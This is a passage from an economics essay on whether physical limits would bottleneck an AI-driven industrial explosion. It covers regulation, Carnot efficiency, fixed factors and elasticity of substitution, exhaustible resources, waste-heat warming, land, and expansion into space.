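Governments could forbid or delay robot factories, but Binder doubts that they could stop their spread altogether, because a country that allowed them would soon be far richer and better armed than its rivals. The small effect of initial investment supports his view, because a permissive country that could invest only a thousandth of world output might still catch up with the rest of the world in about a decade.

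That calculation assumes the country could buy whatever machinery it needed. If it could not make its own advanced chips or machine tools, a few exporting countries acting together could delay it for years by refusing to sell them. Competition makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but planning rules, safety standards and land disputes could add years to each doubling. Binder points out that such delays would matter less if AI developers had to wait decades for the technology itself, but in this scenario the intelligence explosion has already happened.

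Demand would limit growth less at first. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a rich American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there would be demand for at least three doublings of output. After that, people might have little use for more goods, and growth would depend on what the owners of the machines wanted. Rival governments could keep building for military reasons, but owners without rivals might prefer to stop investing and enjoy what they had.

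Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post introducing an interview with Binder, concludes that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This is a fair assessment of the input-output calculations. They give good reason to think that existing industrial methods would allow output to double every one to four years once machines could do all the necessary work. They provide no evidence on when robots will be able to do that work or whether people will let them.

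## Which physical limits would remain, and how far away are they?

Even if machines could do every physical task and governments let them multiply, superintelligence would not change the laws of nature or the size of the planet. Inputs that these limits keep scarce are the strongest candidates for a bottleneck, because neither automation nor invention can create more of them.

### Natural laws as bottlenecks

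Aghion and colleagues warn that even a fully automated economy with superintelligent AI could depend on an essential task that barely improves. The fastest computer of 2016 did over 100 billion times as many operations a second as the best machine of 1943, but power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits how much more efficient they can get.

The theorem, which comes from the French engineer Sadi Carnot, concerns engines that turn heat into work. Heat does work only while it flows from somewhere hot to somewhere cold, and some of it always ends up on the cold side. The largest fraction that an engine can convert is

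1 − T_cold/T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero, in kelvin. A power station that heats steam to 600 °C (873 K) and cools it to 27 °C (300 K) can turn at most 66% of the heat into electricity. Better alloys would allow hotter steam and so raise the limit, but never to 100%. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, report that the world typically loses at least half of its energy as waste heat during conversion. Even perfect conversion might therefore only double or triple the useful energy from each tonne of fuel.

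Manufacturing has similar limits. Extracting a metal from its ore takes a minimum amount of energy that depends only on the chemistry. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, this minimum is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram for most materials, and bulk industrial processes are already fairly close to it. No level of intelligence could therefore reduce the energy needed to make steel from ore to a hundredth of what it is today.

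These limits matter most when tasks are complements. Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, that cognitive tasks account for half of all costs and become free, and that productivity in every other task can rise by only 50%. Making cognitive tasks free doubles output, and the other improvements raise it by another 50%, so output triples and then stops growing. Aghion and colleagues conclude that an economy like this has no singularity and may not grow much further.

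Power stations are an example of a technology that can't improve much, because Carnot's theorem limits how much electricity they can produce from a tonne of fuel. But the theorem doesn't limit how many power stations robots can build, so the supply of electricity could still grow.

### A maximum on physical productivity

In Aghion and colleagues' equation for physical invention, productivity at physical tasks can rise forever, but in a footnote they suggest an alternative in which productivity has a fixed maximum. Trammell and Korinek describe a similar case, in which the number of possible technologies is finite. The exponent for diminishing returns to research, β, must then eventually rise without bound, and technological growth stops.

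A maximum on productivity would also limit output if the numbers of machines and workers were fixed, but if machines can build more machines, it limits only the growth rate. In the earlier example with a construction delay of six months, making machines ten times as productive raised the growth rate from 0.59 to 2.4 a year. If engineers could never improve on those machines, output would keep growing at that rate, rising elevenfold every year. For output to level off, the economy would have to run short of something that machines can't produce.

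### Growth with a fixed factor

Suppose that machines do all the work, but production also needs a fixed factor, such as land, which earns a share ν of income. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and the fixed factor is 1, output is

Y = TFP · K^(1−ν) · X^ν

where K is the stock of machines and X is the amount of the fixed factor. In steady growth, machines multiply at the same rate g as output, while X does not grow at all. The growth rate is therefore

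g = growth of TFP + (1−ν) · g

and solving for g gives

g = growth of TFP/ν

With TFP growth of 2% a year and ν = 0.1, output grows by 20% a year, because investment magnifies the gain by a factor of 10. Investment also magnifies the gain in Davidson and colleagues' model.

| Fixed factor's share of income | Growth if TFP grows 1% a year | Growth if TFP grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 3.3% |
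| 0.2 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 40% |

The first row describes today's economy, where labour is the fixed factor. Under full automation, the fixed factor would instead be natural resources, which Trammell and Korinek say earn less than 5% of income, a share that is not rising appreciably. By their figures, this change of fixed factor alone would raise the growth rate more than tenfold.

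Growth could be faster still if output also funded automated research. If the number of machines grows in proportion to output, it is proportional to TFP^(1/ν). If research effort rises in the same proportion and λ is 1, the growth rate of TFP is proportional to TFP^(1/ν − β), so it keeps rising as long as 1/ν is greater than β. With the economy-wide β of 3.1, a fixed factor with a share below about 32% would not prevent an explosion. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates the equivalent threshold that inputs which investment can increase must account for at least 68% of production. This is why land's 10% share made so little difference to Davidson and colleagues' results.

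These calculations assume σ = 1, which can't hold once machines become extremely abundant relative to resources. In an economy where each machine initially produces 0.8 machines a year, a tenth of all machines wear out annually and ν is 0.1, growth without new technology would stop only when output per machine had fallen to an eighth of its initial level. By then, there would be a billion times as many machines on the same land. No planet could power that many, so at some point machines must become poor substitutes for the resources they run on.

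### When resources are hard to replace

If σ is below 1, a fixed factor caps output unless the economy learns to use it more efficiently. The earlier cost-share formula gives the ceiling. If every other input became unlimited, output would rise by a factor of

(1/ν)^(σ/(1−σ))

where ν is the fixed factor's share of income today.

| Share today | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
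| 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | 500 billion |
| 10% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

The small share of income that goes to resources is therefore only mildly reassuring. Resources that earn 5% of income today could still limit output to less than four times its present level if σ were 0.3 and their supply could not grow. Economists usually find that σ between energy and other inputs is well below 1 over short periods but significantly higher over longer ones. Trammell and Korinek infer that the resource share has stayed low because people kept inventing ways to use resources more efficiently.

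Doubling the efficiency with which the economy uses the fixed factor doubles the ceiling on output. In the long run, output can therefore grow no faster than this efficiency. Trammell and Korinek show that growth eventually slows down if β is greater than λ, even when machines do all production and research. But the slowdown comes late. With β = 3.1, growth can speed up until the fixed factor's share of income reaches 32%. If the share starts at 5%, output first has to rise relative to the efficiency with which the economy uses the factor, by about 6.5-fold if σ is 0.5 and about 270-fold if σ is 0.75.

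### Running down a finite stock

Unlike land, which remains after a harvest, oil is gone once burned. In the 1970s, several economists asked whether an economy could last forever on a resource like oil. Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, notes that worry about natural resources is old, and that in Malthus's day it concerned land.

The answer again depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource. Sinn (1981), summarising work by Stiglitz and Robert Solow, reports that consumption can stay constant forever if σ is above 1. At σ = 1, it can do so if capital's share of income is larger than the resource's, a condition from Solow's *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (1973). If capital earns 30% of income and the resource 10%, an economy that doubles its machines can produce the same output with an eighth of the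 resource. Annual use can then fall fast enough that total use never exceeds the stock. Full automation would make this easier. If machines earned 90% and the resource still earned 10%, doubling the machines would allow resource use to fall by a factor of 512.

Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal (1974) showed that when σ is below 1, each tonne of the resource can support only a limited amount of output. A finite stock therefore supports a finite total, and without new technology production must eventually fall towards zero. Stiglitz added steady technological progress to the case of σ = 1 and found that consumption per person can last if technology's growth rate, divided by the resource's share, at least matches population growth. The same ratio appears in the formula for a fixed factor.

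The pessimistic case applies to fuels, and to ores if nobody recycles the metal, but not to sunlight, which arrives at the same rate no matter how much people have already used. With enough energy, machines can recover metals from scrap or poor rock. Trammell and Korinek make this point about the rare-earth metals in electronics, which are spread through the Earth's crust at low concentrations. The lasting limit on physical production is therefore the amount of energy people can use each year.

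### How much energy can the Earth take?

Balbi and Lingam, who study the habitability of planets, put human energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours. That averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, but the Earth's surface is four times as large as the disc that faces the sun, and the planet reflects 30% of the light. So the Earth absorbs 238 watts per square metre on average, about 6,000 times human energy use. Energy use would have to double 12.5 times to match that.

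Heat would cause trouble much earlier. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and energy from nuclear reactors or fossil fuels adds to what the planet receives from the sun. The Earth then warms until it radiates the extra heat into space. Since radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, and the average surface temperature is 288 K, Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming comes to

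warming = 288 · [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre. The table applies it to several levels of energy use.

| Energy use compared with 2022 | Doublings | Warming | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 5.9 | 0.7 °C | Waste heat is 1% of absorbed sunlight |
| 500 times | 9.0 | 6 °C | Biodiversity might collapse worldwide |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 12 °C | Large regions become too hot for people |
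| 4,300 times | 12.1 | 42 °C | The planet could start to lose its water |
| 6,000 times | 12.5 | 54 °C | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight |
| 11,000 times | 13.4 | 85 °C | The average surface temperature reaches 100 °C |

At 60 times today's energy use, waste heat would be 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as the 2.7 that greenhouse gases from human activity add now. The formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to forecasts of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in detailed climate simulations.

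*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets its limit at the last row, where the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water, and calls this a barrier that no gain in efficiency can bypass. Greater efficiency would not raise this limit on energy use, but it would increase the amount of goods produced at the limit. People would have had to stop this growth or leave Earth several doublings earlier.

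The 1% mark is more a warning level than a hard limit. In the same energy balance, raising the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects from 30% to 30.7% would cancel the extra heat. An economy 60 times larger than today's could probably afford to do this, though changing the planet's reflectivity would have side effects.

Solar power on the ground heats the planet less, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes from light that would otherwise have been reflected into space. For perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels, Balbi and Lingam's equations give extra heat equal to 30% of the energy produced, which would move the 1% mark from 60 times today's energy use to 200 times. Real panels that are 25% efficient add more, about 1.2 units of heat for each unit of electricity, though less if the ground beneath them was already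 dark. A nuclear power station that is 40% efficient adds 2.5 units.

How soon an industrial explosion would reach these levels depends on how fast energy use grows. If energy use grew by 2% a year, roughly its average since 1800, it would reach the 1% mark in about 200 years and match absorbed sunlight in about 440. If it doubled every three and a half years, the slower of the rates estimated for a robot economy, those times would fall to 21 and 44 years. If it doubled every year, they would fall to 6 and 12.5 years.

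### Land

Land leaves about as much room for growth as waste heat does. Towns, roads and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. Building on all of it would allow a 67-fold expansion, or about six doublings. People would not want that, since it would leave no farms or forests. But robots don't need habitable land. They could build in deserts, underground, at sea or on many floors, so land limits factories less than it limits farms.

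The two limits also interact, because collecting sunlight takes space. Panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight would have to cover about 4% of the Earth's surface to supply 60 times today's energy use. That is some 20 million square kilometres, more than 13 times the area people have built on so far. Covering the entire planet with these panels would supply only about 1,500 times today's energy use, so an economy that ran on them would run out of surface after ten and a half doublings of its energy use.

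### Beyond Earth

Moving industry into space would relax both limits. At the Earth's distance from the sun, 1,360 watts cross each square metre, so the sun's total output is about 4 × 10^26 watts. That is 20 trillion times human energy use, which would have to double about 44 times to reach it. The factories would have to be in space too because, as Balbi and Lingam point out, beaming the power down to Earth would heat the planet just as other added energy does.

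Beyond the solar system, exponential growth becomes impossible because, as Erdil and Besiroglu note, nothing can expand into space faster than light. A civilisation that spreads in every direction at a constant speed gains resources in proportion to the cube of time, so they grow by about 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a thousand years. This limit matters little in the first decades after an intelligence explosion, because nobody has yet built a factory away from Earth that could supply its own materials.

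### How serious are these bottlenecks?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "unlikely" that scarce land, energy or capital would prevent explosive growth, and "very unlikely" that fundamental physical laws would. They define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year. Both judgements assume AI that can replace people in most or all work.

World growth has sped up about thirtyfold since people began farming, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, slow population growth. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single event, and they lower it after looking at particular resources.

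They estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold by one method and ten-thousandfold by another. The figure of 6,000 from Balbi and Lingam's data is between the two. Land is a tighter limit, so they estimate that output could grow at least a hundredfold, even with no improvement in efficiency. At 30% a year, that would take 17 or 18 years. They conclude that growth could be explosive as long as the transition to full automation took 20 years or less, though their own numbers imply a slightly shorter limit.

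Capital is a different kind of limit because it depends on how quickly people can build it. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China's economy grew by about 10% a year for a long period and by 15% in its best years, so explosive growth of 30% a year would need only twice China's best rate. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because China could copy factories that already worked elsewhere and buy equipment from abroad, whereas a world economy growing at 30% would have to make all its own equipment.

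Their argument is convincing about the total amounts of energy and land. It is less informative about whether supply could expand quickly enough at each step, because an economy thousands of times below a physical limit can still wait three years for a power line. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century, given near-complete automation, at about even. Much of their doubt comes from regulation and the pace of automation.

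### Three different claims about limits

People who cite physical limits may mean that output can never be infinite, that growth can't become much faster, or that output can't rise far above today's level. The evidence for these claims differs greatly.

| Limit | Does it rule out infinite output? | Much faster growth? | Much higher output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum on physical productivity | Yes, at any given date | Only if machines can't multiply | Only if machines can't multiply |
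| Fixed factor, σ = 1 | Only if research doesn't speed up | No | No |
| Fixed factor, σ below 1 | Yes, unless efficiency can rise forever | Only for long periods, if σ is low | Only if σ is low and efficiency stalls |
| Sunlight, waste heat and land | Yes, for physical goods on Earth | No | No |
| Speed of light | Yes, for physical goods anywhere | No | No |

Physical output cannot be infinite under the laws of thermodynamics, because each tonne of metal takes a minimum amount of energy to produce and the energy available each year is finite. This does not limit the value of what people produce, which can rise without more material, as it has with computer chips.

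Output could still rise a lot unless some bottleneck binds soon, and neither energy nor land is likely to. Sixty times today's energy use would support at least 60 times as many physical goods if production became no less efficient. By comparison, growth of 2% a year has raised US income per person about 20-fold in a century and a half. For output to be capped at only three or four times today's level, σ would have to be low and some resource's supply would have to be unable to grow. No major resource clearly has such a limit yet.

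Kording and Marinescu's simulations showed that an economy can also grow extremely fast on its way to a ceiling. But distant limits restrict how long fast growth can last. If an economy doubled its energy use every year, waste heat would become a serious problem after about six years, and the seventh doubling would add about as much heat as the first six combined.
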